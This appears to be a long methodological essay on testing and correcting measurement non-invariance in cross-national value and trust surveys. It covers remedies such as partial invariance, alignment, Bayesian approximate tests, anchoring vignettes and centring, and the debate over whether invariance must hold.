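A failed test shows that loadings or intercepts differ, but not why. The cross-cultural psychologist Fons van de Vijver and his co-authors sorted the causes into construct bias, method bias and item bias. Construct bias occurs when the quantity being measured is made up of different things in different cultures. Method bias comes from how researchers run a survey or how people use answer scales, so it tends to affect many items at once. Item bias comes from a problem with a particular item, such as a poor translation.

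Emancipative values show construct bias. If people in some country who want obedient children are at least as tolerant of divorce as other people there, then autonomy and choice are not parts of a single outlook in that country, and rewording the questions would not change that. Sokolov suggests that choice is more comparable across countries than the other components because almost all traditional societies had strict norms about sex and reproduction, so people everywhere have a view about relaxing them. Permissive parenting and political liberty are more Western ideas.

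Construct bias and item bias can overlap, as they do in Choice. The countries that fitted worst in the two problematic waves, among them Algeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, all have Muslim majorities. In most of them, the homosexuality item had a much lower loading than average, and usually a lower intercept, while the abortion item typically had a higher loading than average. Sokolov attributes this to Islamic law, which treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in certain circumstances, so people can be fairly liberal about abortion and divorce but not about homosexuality. Some respondents may also hide tolerant views because of social pressure. He argues that the national averages are still meaningful, because tolerance of homosexuality really is low in these countries. This seems right for the homosexuality item alone, but it is a less convincing defence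 of the three-item average, which is supposed to measure one value.

Method bias can come from how a survey is administered. In the European Social Survey's first round, about two thirds of respondents gave their ratings aloud to an interviewer, but almost everyone in Finland and Sweden, and half the sample in Norway, filled in the portraits on paper and posted them back. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they want to be rich than to tick a box at home. If so, a gap between Sweden's and Spain's scores would partly reflect whether people answered on paper or aloud.

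Scores can also differ because people in different countries use answer scales differently. Hester van Herk, Ype Poortinga and Theo Verhallen compared six European countries in 2004 and found that respondents in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more and gave more extreme answers than those in Britain, France and Germany. This fits the suspicion about the Spanish scores above but does not prove it.

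Sokolov gives an invented example of how large the effect could be. Two countries are equally favourable to something, and respondents rate it from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer the end of the scale, their average approaches 4. If people in the other avoid the end, their average approaches 3. The scores then differ by a third of the scale's range. This is a limiting case, and Sokolov cites research showing that average differences in response style between countries are often small.

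Large samples do not help with such a bias. Sokolov writes the answer y of person i in country g to item j as

y_ijg = η_ijg + u_jg + ε_ijg

where η is the person's true view, ε is individual error and u is an error that everyone in the country shares. When researchers average over thousands of people, ε cancels out and u remains. If u pushes several items in the same direction, it also makes the country averages of those items correlate more strongly than the underlying views do. In Sokolov's simulation, this easily doubled the correlation between countries relative to the one between individuals. His real example is milder. Countries with higher choice scores have fewer people willing to fight for their country, with a correlation of −0.50 using raw averages and −0.44 using averages adjusted for measurement error.

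### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

Respondents may also judge themselves against the people around them. A man who is 1.80 metres tall is likely to call himself average in the Netherlands and tall in Indonesia. Steven Heine, Darrin Lehman, Kaiping Peng and Joseph Greenholtz called this the reference-group effect in a 2002 paper, *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (A Likert scale is the familiar row of options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".)

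Experts on East Asian and North American cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic, but questionnaires did not show the expected difference. When Heine and colleagues told respondents which group to compare themselves with, the expected difference grew. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country than between people in different countries. This makes sense if people in the same country judge themselves against a more similar standard.

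The reference-group effect is usually a kind of method bias, since it can affect every item in a scale, and the invariance tests may not detect it at all. If people rate themselves relative to a local standard, a higher standard lowers each item's intercept in proportion to the item's loading. The scalar test cannot distinguish this shift from a difference in the latent mean. If each country's standard is its own average, every country gets the same estimated mean, and the scale passes the scalar test with a perfect fit, however much the countries really differ.

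The portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire seem prone to this problem. Someone who helps neighbours every week might rate a portrait of a helpful person "very much like me" in a city where few people do so, but only "like me" in a village where everyone does.

### A changed item

Translation is the most obvious source of item bias. Ronald Hambleton described a well-known case in 1994. An international school test asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live, and the Swedish translation said "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. Swedish pupils could therefore get the item right more often than equally knowledgeable pupils who read it in English. In the factor model, the translation raised one item's intercept and left the others unchanged, which the scalar test can easily detect.

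A translation can make a portrait sound more or less admirable, which shifts its intercept, just as a translation that gives away the answer shifts the intercept of a test question. Countries that share a language reach higher levels of invariance on the European Social Survey's portraits than countries that don't. Translation may be one reason, but countries that share a language tend to have other things in common too.

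### What happened to the rankings

Yang and Ma examined how a country ranking changes when the scale behind it fails a scalar test. They reanalysed the trust-in-scientists scale, which has 12 items on four dimensions. They adjusted the scores for differences in loadings and intercepts, but the adjustment gave usable results for only two of the dimensions, benevolence and openness. After the adjustment, 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed places in the ranking. The median move was three places and the largest was 15. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.971.

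Most of this reshuffling came from dropping half of the scale and had little to do with invariance. When Yang and Ma ranked the countries by the unadjusted scores on the same two dimensions, again 62 changed places, by a median of three. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Rankings compared | Countries that moved | Median move | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four dimensions and two unadjusted dimensions | 62 | 3 | 15 |
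| Original four dimensions and two adjusted dimensions | 62 | 3 | 15 |
| Two unadjusted dimensions and two adjusted dimensions | 36 | 1 | 11 |

The same applies to another of their results. In the original study, people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less. This association was no longer significant with the adjusted scores, but the unadjusted scores on the same two dimensions gave a similar coefficient. Non-invariance may still matter for this scale, because the adjustment failed on the other two dimensions, which may be the least comparable ones.

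Sokolov's results for choice support the same conclusion. He compared countries' raw averages with his adjusted averages in four of the six survey waves. The correlation was between 0.905 and 0.935 in three of them and 0.817 in the other, which was the least invariant of all six waves.

Trust in other people shows a larger change. The standard survey question asks whether "most people can be trusted" or you need to be very careful. It is one of the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, and researchers have used it for decades to compare countries. They can't estimate a loading or intercept for a single item, so none of the tests described so far can show whether the question is invariant.

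Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, estimated whom respondents in each country include in "most people". They used questions the World Values Survey had added about trust in particular groups, some close to the respondent, such as family and neighbours, and some distant, such as strangers and foreigners. In each of 51 countries, they examined how answers to the standard question about "most people" related to trust in close and distant groups. If the answers mainly follow trust in distant groups, respondents take "most people" to include strangers, and the country has a wide trust radius. If they mainly follow trust in close groups, the radius is narrow.

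*How General Is Trust in “Most People”?* reports that in 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle. But the radius, or how wide a range of people respondents had in mind, varied a great deal. It was wider in wealthy countries and much narrower in Confucian ones. In The Local's news report on the study, *Survey* (2011), Welzel named South Korea as having an especially narrow radius, followed by Thailand and China.

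This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, 55% of people in country A say that most people can be trusted, but they are thinking of relatives and colleagues, and only 15% would trust a stranger. In country B, 40% say that most people can be trusted, but they are thinking of strangers, and 35% would trust one. Country A scores 15 points higher on the standard question but 20 points lower on trust in strangers, which is what researchers meant to measure.

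China resembles country A. It had usually ranked among the world's more trusting countries on the standard question, which puzzled researchers who associated trust with wealth and democracy. When Delhey and colleagues replaced the standard score with one that accounted for the radius, some countries' ranks changed sharply, and East Asian countries lost ground. Sweden, Switzerland and Norway led the new ranking, and Turkey, Rwanda, and Trinidad and Tobago came last. The Nordic countries had also scored well on the standard question, so the correction affected the top ranks less than the ranks of countries with a narrow radius.

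*But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* (2013), a study of 29 European societies, likewise found that the radius depends on economic modernisation in particular. People generally trust acquaintances more than strangers, so a narrow radius inflates the standard score, especially in poorer countries. The standard question therefore tends to understate how much more people in rich countries trust strangers. This shared national error weakens the relationship between a country's wealth and its trust in strangers, whereas the shared errors in Sokolov's examples strengthened relationships between countries.

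## How have survey researchers dealt with failed invariance tests?

The correction for trust was possible only because the World Values Survey also included questions about trust in strangers and other specific groups. Researchers rarely have a second set of questions like this, so most have to work with the items that failed the test. They can use several statistical methods to do this. Researchers who are still planning a survey can also change how they ask the questions.

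### Partial invariance

Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén proposed one of the earliest remedies in 1989. The researcher fits the scalar model and drops the equality constraint that worsens the fit most, so that the affected item's loading or intercept can differ between groups. Researchers usually identify this constraint with the modification index, which estimates how much chi-square would fall if a given constraint were dropped. They drop constraints one at a time until the model fits. The items that still have equal loadings and intercepts serve as anchors, and the comparison of latent means relies only on them.

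This works well in the earlier example of two checkpoints where only item 4 drifted. Once item 4 has its own intercept at each checkpoint, the estimated change in benevolence comes from the other three items and is correctly zero.

Each latent variable needs at least two anchors. A single anchor can't reveal a problem, because some latent mean will always reproduce its average exactly. Most values in the European Social Survey have only two portraits, so both must serve as anchors. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier comparison of the 21-item questionnaire with a 40-item version in Poland and Germany. The longer version reached scalar invariance for every value except stimulation, which the researchers attributed to the extra items.

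Evidence on how well partial invariance works is mixed. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found it insufficient for comparing groups, but also a detailed simulation from 2019 in which it did as well as newer methods under various conditions. The search for deviant items can pick up chance patterns in the data, and it becomes unmanageable with many groups. With fifty countries, the researcher would have to compare every item across 1,225 pairs.

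### Alignment

Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén designed the alignment method for such cases. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, explain how it works. The researcher first fits the configural model, giving every group a latent mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This produces a loading λ₀ and an intercept τ₀ for each item in each group. Any other choice of latent mean κ and variance ψ fits the data equally well, provided the loading and intercept change to match:

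λ = λ₀/√ψ

τ = τ₀ − κλ₀/√ψ

The software then searches for the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. For every pair of groups, it adds a penalty for each difference, roughly equal to the square root of that difference. One difference of 0.8 adds 0.89, while four differences of 0.2 add 1.79 in total. The solution therefore tends to have a few large deviations and many tiny ones rather than a moderate deviation in every item.

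When only item 4 drifts, a change of zero in the latent mean leaves a single difference of 0.8, on that item, and gives a total penalty of 0.89. The scalar model's estimate of 0.24 standard deviations spreads the misfit over all four items and gives a total penalty of 2.09. The alignment estimate is therefore zero, the same as under partial invariance, but it doesn't require a step-by-step search.

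But suppose fine-tuning raises the intercepts of items 1, 2 and 3 by half their loadings and leaves item 4 alone. Benevolence has not changed, but the correct estimate of zero now gives a loss of 1.89. An estimated rise of 0.5 makes the first three items match exactly and leaves only item 4 out of line, by 0.4, for a loss of 0.63. Alignment therefore estimates that benevolence rose by half a standard deviation and flags item 4, the only item whose intercept stayed the same. A search with modification indices would make the same mistake. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that if most of the items deviate by the same amount, the method treats them as the invariant ones.

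As a rough guide, Muthén and Asparouhov consider alignment results trustworthy when no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts deviate. They tried alignment on 17 questions from a test of civic knowledge that 14-year-olds in 14 countries took in 1999 and 2009. The scalar model clearly failed. After alignment, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings still deviated, an average of 22%. Latent means depend mainly on the thresholds, so the average slightly understates the problem, but simulations based on the same estimates recovered the means well. Knowledge had fallen in most of the countries. Muthén and Asparouhov suggest checking whether a different order of questions or less motivated pupils explains part of the fall, which alignment cannot determine.

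Leitgöb and colleagues add that the percentage of deviating parameters matters less than whether the true pattern is also the simplest one. If it is, alignment can succeed even when half the parameters deviate, but researchers can't check this condition from the survey answers. Alignment also starts from the configural model, so it can't fix an index that fails at that step, as Welzel's emancipative values did.

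### Approximate invariance

Under partial invariance, each parameter is either exactly equal across groups or completely free to differ. In 2012, Muthén and Asparouhov proposed a compromise that lets every loading and intercept differ a little between groups. This is the lenient Bayesian test that Davidov and colleagues applied to six rounds of the European Social Survey. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for these differences. A common choice is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should be within 0.2 of zero. The software combines the prior with the survey answers, and the researcher checks whether the resulting model could plausibly have produced those answers.

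Cieciuch and colleagues tried this on the questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 values, with answers from 3,011 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. They used 48 of the 57 items because the other nine had not reflected their intended values well in earlier work. An exact test on the same data had supported scalar invariance for ten values, but only five held in all eight countries, even with partial invariance counted as a pass. Seven failed everywhere, including achievement, tradition and the dependability part of benevolence.

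With a prior variance of 0.01, 16 of the 19 values passed the approximate test. Stimulation, achievement and humility failed, so the researchers raised the variance to 0.02 for those three, and all three then passed. Stimulation's failure was surprising because it had passed the exact test in all eight countries, and the approximate test is supposed to be more lenient. It probably failed because the two tests judge fit by different criteria.

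"Approximately invariant" is a weak claim if researchers raise the prior variance until a value passes. Cieciuch and colleagues ask whether variances of 0.01 and 0.02 are too liberal, and they warn that it is too early to replace exact tests with approximate ones. They used convenience samples of students, and their model treated the six answer categories as a continuous scale. Some individual items also deviated from the prior. For instance, the intercept of "being creative is important to him" did so in both Finland and Poland, although the value that the item measures passed.

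The method assumes that the differences are small and cancel out. If every benevolence item drifts upward by 0.2, each drift looks unremarkable under a prior variance of 0.01, but with an average loading of 0.8 the latent mean would appear to rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When an item deviates by a large amount, the prior pulls its estimate toward the average and pushes the estimates for the other items away from their true values. Leitgöb and colleagues also cite work in which models that fit well still distorted the ranking of countries.

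### Does the violation change the conclusion?

Oberski (2013), in *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance*, proposed a way to estimate how much a failed invariance test matters, which the test result alone does not show. The researcher chooses a quantity of interest, such as a difference in latent means, and fits the model with all the equality constraints. A statistic called the EPC-interest (for "expected parameter change") then estimates how much that quantity would change if the researcher dropped a particular constraint.

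An earlier draft of the paper tests the EPC-interest on simulated data. Two groups differed by 0.20 in their latent means, and one of three items had an intercept 0.3 higher in one group. With 500 respondents per group, the scalar model estimated the difference in means at 0.31. The EPC-interest for the constraint that held this item's intercept equal across groups was −0.11, which brings the estimate back to 0.20. When the intercept differed by 0.8, the EPC-interest overcorrected somewhat, changing the estimate from 0.50 to 0.15.

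The draft also applies the method to real data, with results that contradict the fit indices in both directions. One analysis compared democracy scores in countries with a free, partly free or unfree press and concluded that democracy does not rise in a straight line with press freedom. The scalar model fitted very poorly, with a CFI of 0.682. Overturning the conclusion would have required a shift of at least 2 in the partly free group or 1 in the free group, but dropping any single constraint moved the partly free group by at most 1.13 and the free group by much less. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the statistic assumes that the model without the constraint is roughly right, and here RMSEA was 0.232, far above the usual limits, even with no equality constraints.

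The other analysis estimated how strongly people's values predict their attitudes to immigration in 19 countries. The metric model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.95 and an RMSEA of 0.01. There were 323 equality constraints and 76 regression coefficients, so the software calculated 24,548 EPC-interest values. Four of the constraints moved a coefficient by more than 0.1, and all four concerned the item about whether immigrants should have needed work skills, in Slovenia, France, Hungary and Ireland. The original researchers had also freed four loadings, but different ones, because they used modification indices and similar measures, which identified the biggest differences in the items rather than the ones that affected their results.

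This is probably the most useful of the statistical remedies, since it estimates how much a failure of invariance would change the results readers care about. In 2015, Oberski, Vermunt and Moors extended it to categorical answers, including the World Values Survey's postmaterialism rankings, in *Evaluating measurement invariance in categorical data latent variable models with the epc-interest*. But the original version examines one constraint at a time, so several small biases in the same direction can go unnoticed. Like the scalar test, it also can't detect a drift that is exactly proportional to the loadings.

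### Comparing fewer groups

Researchers can also compare only the groups for which the model holds. Davidov and colleagues did this when they compared Denmark with Spain instead of ranking all 20 countries. Leitgöb and colleagues describe two tools for finding comparable groups. Mixture multigroup factor analysis sorts countries into clusters that share loadings or intercepts, while the Measurement Invariance Explorer measures how comparable each pair of countries is and plots the results as a network. These tools suit data in which countries form regional or religious blocs. Alignment and the Bayesian method both assume that most groups are alike, and such blocs violate that assumption.

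Finding clusters of countries within which invariance holds does not justify comparisons between clusters, which are often the interesting ones. A researcher who wants to know whether Swedes value security less than Turks gains little from learning that Swedes are comparable with Norwegians. Searching many possible sets of countries also makes it likely that some will pass the test by chance.

### Translation and pretesting

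Many item biases are easier to prevent than to correct. The European Social Survey uses team translation, in which two translators work independently from the same source questionnaire. They then meet with a reviewer who knows survey design, compare their versions line by line, and agree on a wording. Someone with final responsibility resolves any remaining disagreements, and the team tests the result on respondents and records its decisions.

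In back-translation, an older check, another translator turns the text back into the original language. This would probably have missed the Swedish item about the bird with "swimming feet". The Swedish word is the normal term for webbed feet, so a competent translator would have written "webbed feet", matching the original English. A reviewer who knew that the question tested where the bird lives was more likely to notice that the word gives away the answer.

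Pretesting can reveal misunderstandings that translators would miss. In a cognitive interview, respondents explain what they took a question to mean and how they chose an answer. Web probing does the same with open follow-up questions in an online survey. Asking "Whom did you have in mind?" after the question about trusting "most people" could have shown decades earlier that respondents in some countries were thinking mainly of people they knew.

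These procedures assume that an equivalent question exists and that the team can recognise it. They can't repair construct bias, which does not come from the wording. Leitgöb and colleagues say that survey data rarely show full invariance, despite considerable effort to make surveys comparable.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed another design in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. It measures how each respondent uses the answer scale. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people described in short vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so systematic differences in the vignette ratings should come from how respondents use the scale.

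Here is an invented example with a six-point scale. Two respondents rate how well the portrait of someone who takes care of close people fits themselves, Ana, who visits her sick father once a month, and Ben, who visits his every day. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores random error, a respondent's rescaled level is

level = (own rating − Ana's rating) / (Ben's rating − Ana's rating)

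This puts Ana at 0 and Ben at 1 for everybody.

| | Own rating | Rating of Ana | Rating of Ben | Rescaled level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Respondent 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

Respondent 1 has the higher raw rating, but respondent 2 has the higher rescaled level because she applies a stricter standard to everyone. The formula assumes that the steps of the answer scale are equal. King and colleagues also give a version that needs only the order of the ratings. In that version, respondent 1 rates herself level with Ben, and respondent 2 rates herself above him.

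Researchers tried the order-based version of the vignette method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, who rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing comparable had happened in China. Adjusting the self-ratings using the vignettes reversed the order. One vignette described Moses, who has no clean drinking water, can't vote, and believes nobody in the government cares. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. The reversal is hard to dismiss, although the samples came from only a few provinces in each country.

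The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that people use the answer scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for example, modest respondents hold themselves to a stricter standard than they apply to Ana and Ben. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. If daily visits to a sick father are a sign of devotion in one country and an ordinary duty in another, Ben's vignette can't serve as a common reference point for the two countries.

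When both assumptions hold, vignettes can correct a bias that the scalar test cannot detect. A stricter local standard, for instance, lowers people's ratings of Ana and Ben as well as of themselves. But vignettes make the survey longer, since King and colleagues usually use five to seven for each question. With their fuller statistical model, only a sample of the respondents needs to rate the vignettes.

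### Centring

Researchers can also centre each respondent's scores on their own average rating, which, unlike using vignettes, requires no new questions. Centring can remove a uniform rise in ratings, but it barely corrects for a single deviant item. If the four-item benevolence scale were part of a 57-item questionnaire, the drift of 0.8 in item 4 would raise the benevolence score by 0.2 and the overall average by only 0.014. Centring would therefore leave 0.186 of the false rise in place.

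Centring also removes information about overall level. Someone who rates every portrait 6 and someone who rates every portrait 2 both get a centred score of 0 on every value, even if the first person really does care more about everything. Schwartz's theory concerns the priority of values over one another, so this loss is acceptable for many purposes, but not when researchers want to know whether people have come to care more about several values at once.

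The correlations between values change as well. Suppose a questionnaire measures k values with the same number of items each, and every centred score has variance v. One respondent's centred scores always add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero. Writing c for the average covariance between two scores,

kv + k(k − 1)c = 0, so c = −v/(k − 1)

The average correlation between centred scores is therefore −1/(k − 1), whatever the respondents are like. It is −0.11 with ten values and −0.33 with four broad values, so four unrelated values would appear to conflict. Each centred score can also be calculated from the others, so a researcher can't enter the full set into one regression or fit the usual factor model to it. Researchers have to test invariance with the uncentred ratings instead.

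### Where the anchors come from

All these methods need something to stay the same across groups. Partial invariance and alignment rely on a set of items that work the same way in every group. The Bayesian method assumes that differences in how items work cancel out, and centring assumes that the overall average means the same for everyone. Vignettes rely on every group understanding the fictional people in the same way. King and colleagues point out a problem with finding anchors inside a questionnaire: researchers often judge each item against the average of the others, so an item being tested in one comparison is assumed to be sound in the next.

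An anchor from outside the questionnaire avoids this circularity. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives the examples of checking reported voting against public records and self-rated health against medical tests. No such record or test exists for benevolence. The nearest equivalent is behaviour, such as giving money away, but a researcher who uses it must assume that a gift of a given size reflects the same amount of benevolence in every group.

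## Must invariance hold before groups can be compared?

Some researchers think the search for anchors is mostly unnecessary. After Alemán and Woods reported that the World Values Survey indices were hard to compare across countries, Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that researchers should judge a value index by how well it predicts other things, rather than by how closely its items correlate. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) developed the argument, and the journal that published it also published two replies and a rejoinder.

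Welzel and colleagues say that invariance tests fail largely because answer scales have a minimum and a maximum. When countries' averages differ a lot, some lie close to one of these limits, which distorts the statistics even if everyone understands the items the same way. They also say that the components of an index like emancipative values define it, so they need not correlate with each other. In their view, links with outside variables are a better test of such an index, and failed invariance tests made no difference to those links.

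### Answers near the end of a scale

The argument about scale ends is easiest to see with a yes/no item. If a share p of people say yes, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when half say yes and only 0.0475 when 95% do. Factor analysis uses how answers to different items vary together, and answers to an item that nearly everyone endorses vary too little to provide much information.

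Correlations can also mislead. Suppose 95% of people say yes to one item and 50% to another, and everyone who says yes to the second also says yes to the first. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the correlation is only 0.23. A researcher might conclude that the items hardly belong together, although the answers fit a single underlying attitude perfectly.

A sound questionnaire can therefore fail an invariance test. For example, suppose two items work identically in countries A and B. Each answer depends on an underlying continuous response that correlates at 0.7 with the attitude, and people say yes when this response passes a threshold. The attitude varies equally within both countries but is much stronger in B, so 50% say yes to each item in A and 95% in B. The correlation between the two items is then 0.33 in A and 0.20 in B. If the loadings of every item in a scale shrank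 equally, the change would be modelled as a smaller latent variance and the metric test would pass. But items usually differ in popularity, so their loadings shrink by different amounts and the test fails.

So Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test does not prove that people understand the items differently. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that factor models for ordered answers already deal with this problem. These models estimate the correlation between the continuous responses, which is 0.49 in both countries in the example.

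This answers the objection in principle, but such models still need enough people on both sides of the threshold. In a sample of 1,000 people from country B, only about 12 would say no to both items, compared with two or three if the items were unrelated. The estimated correlation depends heavily on those dozen people, and it couldn't be estimated at all if everyone said yes.

In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) give a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They especially criticise the mainstream version of multi-group factor analysis. The proof doesn't show how much of the non-invariance in a particular survey comes from the ends of the scale. For emancipative values, the ends of the scale can't explain all of it, because Sokolov found some negative loadings. If a stronger attitude makes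 yes more likely on two items, and nothing else connects the answers, their covariance can shrink towards zero near the end of the scale but can't become negative. The negative loadings must have another cause, such as the ranking format of some items or a real difference in how the attitudes fit together.

### Indices by definition

The factor model assumes that a latent variable influences the answers, for example that people's benevolence leads them to rate the benevolence portraits highly. Methodologists call this reflective measurement. In formative measurement, the researcher instead defines the quantity as a combination of its components. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up the units people drink as beer, wine and spirits, and a low correlation between beer and wine is no reason to reject the total.

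Welzel regards emancipative values as an index of this kind. His principle of "compositional substitutability" holds that different mixtures of components are interchangeable if they have the same effects. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a response to Rudnev, he writes that measures are equivalent "whenever they produce the same outcomes". Suppose two countries both score 0.5, one with 0.8 on gender equality and 0.2 on sexual freedom, and the other with the reverse. By this principle, the different mixtures don't matter if, for instance, the two countries protect civil liberties equally well.

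Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative, and don't discuss how much harder this makes validating an index. The objection is stronger for Schwartz's values than for emancipative values. If benevolence is a goal in people's minds, as Schwartz's theory holds, it should influence the ratings of all the benevolence portraits, so those ratings should correlate. A researcher who adopts his theory can't easily dismiss a failed configural test by saying that benevolence is just the average of the items.

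*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (Sokolov, 2021) offers a better candidate for a formative index. The World Values Survey asks how essential various things are to democracy, and three of the items are authoritarian misunderstandings: religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army taking over when the government is incompetent, and people obeying their rulers. Someone who confuses democracy with military rule has no particular reason to confuse it with theocracy, but someone who makes both mistakes is more confused than someone who makes one. The three items failed the configural test across 60 countries. Sokolov argues that factor analysis is the wrong test for them, which seems right.

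Defining an index this way removes the need for its components to correlate, but it does not make them comparable across groups. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, lists what a simple sum assumes: no measurement error, equal contributions from all components, and the same units and reference points in every country. If a survey counts glasses of beer and wine, and a glass of beer is half a litre in one country and a quarter of a litre in another, the totals are not comparable, even though the index does not require beer and wine to correlate. Welzel defends formative definitions by pointing out that medicine defines health. That is a fair defence of the definition, but if the definition includes body temperature, doctors still need thermometers that give the same reading at the same temperature.

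A researcher with a formative index can therefore ignore low or unequal correlations between its components. She can also report that people in one country chose higher answers on average, but to conclude that they hold more emancipative values, she needs each answer to stand for the same position in both countries. To compare how strongly the index predicts something in each country, she needs the index's units to be the same in both.

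Comparing raw averages can require more than scalar invariance. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, find only partial support for the common belief that scalar invariance makes both latent and observed means comparable when answers are ordered categories. For example, suppose an attitude has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in two countries, the item's loading is 1 and its intercept is 0, and people say yes when the continuous response exceeds 1. With an error variance of 1, the share who say yes is Φ(−1/√2), or 24%. With an error variance of 3, it is Φ(−1/2), or 31%. The raw scores differ by seven percentage points even though the loading, intercept, threshold and average attitude are the same.

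### Links with outside variables

Welzel points out that indices with weakly related items often correlate strongly with the outside variables they should predict, and that a score that was mostly noise would not predict them well. This is a reasonable argument against random noise, but an error that everyone in a country shares can itself correlate with those variables.

In 2025, Kodai Kusano, Jaime Napier and John Jost also defended external validation, using a scale of how fair people think their social system is. They deny that invariance tests suit most comparisons between societies. They argue that methodologists developed the tests to select individuals such as students and employees fairly, a task in which group differences are a nuisance, whereas research on societies often studies those differences. Across 30 countries, raw averages on the fairness scale correlated at 0.60 with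 the quality of government. Raw averages also correlated more strongly than alignment-adjusted scores with two of the three outside measures in the study.

Meuleman and colleagues consider this kind of validation circular, because correlating country scores with an outside variable already assumes that the scores are comparable. They also give two examples where violating invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) are more conciliatory in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agreeing that narrow use of factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But they use simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and data on Welzel's choice index to argue that biased scores can correlate with outside variables exactly as a theory predicts.

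The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose countries' true scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5 with national wealth. Suppose also that the observed scores contain a shared national error with a variance of 0.5, unrelated to the true scores.

| Correlation between error and wealth | Correlation between observed score and wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.12 |

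If the error is unrelated to wealth, it weakens the correlation. Sokolov argues that a significant association is then unlikely to be an artefact of measurement error. But if the error rises with wealth, the biased score correlates with wealth at 0.70, higher than a perfect measure would. A researcher who chose the index with the higher correlation would choose the biased one. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues' paper, simulates shifts in item thresholds in a similar setting and finds all three effects.

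The stronger correlations with raw averages therefore don't show that the raw averages are less biased than the aligned ones. They are more convincing if the researcher can rule out errors related to the outcome. For the items on authoritarian notions of democracy, Sokolov compared meaningful predictors with indicators of response bias. Average religiosity explained 53% of the variation between countries in the theocracy item, and political repression explained 64% in the army item. A general tendency to agree with survey questions explained 26% and 20%, respectively. These shares are smaller but still large, and they overlap with the others to an unknown extent, since people in religious or repressive countries may also be more inclined to agree.

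A good correlation across many countries is also weak evidence about how any particular pair compares. If scores correlated at 0.9 with the true values, and both were normally distributed, about one in seven pairs of countries would be in the wrong order.

### Do the adjustments matter?

Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argued in 2023 that invariance isn't necessary for comparing groups. They also argued that neither partial invariance nor alignment is generally better than assuming equal loadings and intercepts, even when researchers know that this assumption is not quite true. They reasoned that researchers usually can't tell from the answers which method's assumptions are correct.

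In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised only item 4, about always helping when asked. Under both partial invariance and alignment, estimated benevolence does not change, while the plain average rises. If the researcher counts helping when asked as part of benevolence, giving item 4 its own intercept discards a real change. But if the higher rating comes only from training on customer-service phrases, the plain average is wrong. Fit indices cannot show which interpretation is correct. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still want evidence that the questions are equivalent. Bratt quotes them as saying that invariance testing "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence".

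David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner make the more limited objection that a failed test shouldn't stop researchers from comparing countries, and they call the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate unscientific. They worry that journals will penalise researchers who collect data in several countries and favour those who study only students on their own campus. That risk is a good reason to publish comparisons that fail the tests, but it doesn't make the comparisons accurate.

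Bratt examined how much the adjustments change in practice, using 546,954 responses to the European Social Survey from 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. The responses covered trust in other people and in political institutions. Scalar invariance failed across countries, yet within each survey round, the countries' raw averages correlated with their aligned scores at 0.994 or more for social trust and 0.983 or more for political trust. However, the raw averages' confidence intervals were too narrow by comparison. Some correlations were also lower when Bratt followed single countries over time. For political trust, the correlation was 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium.

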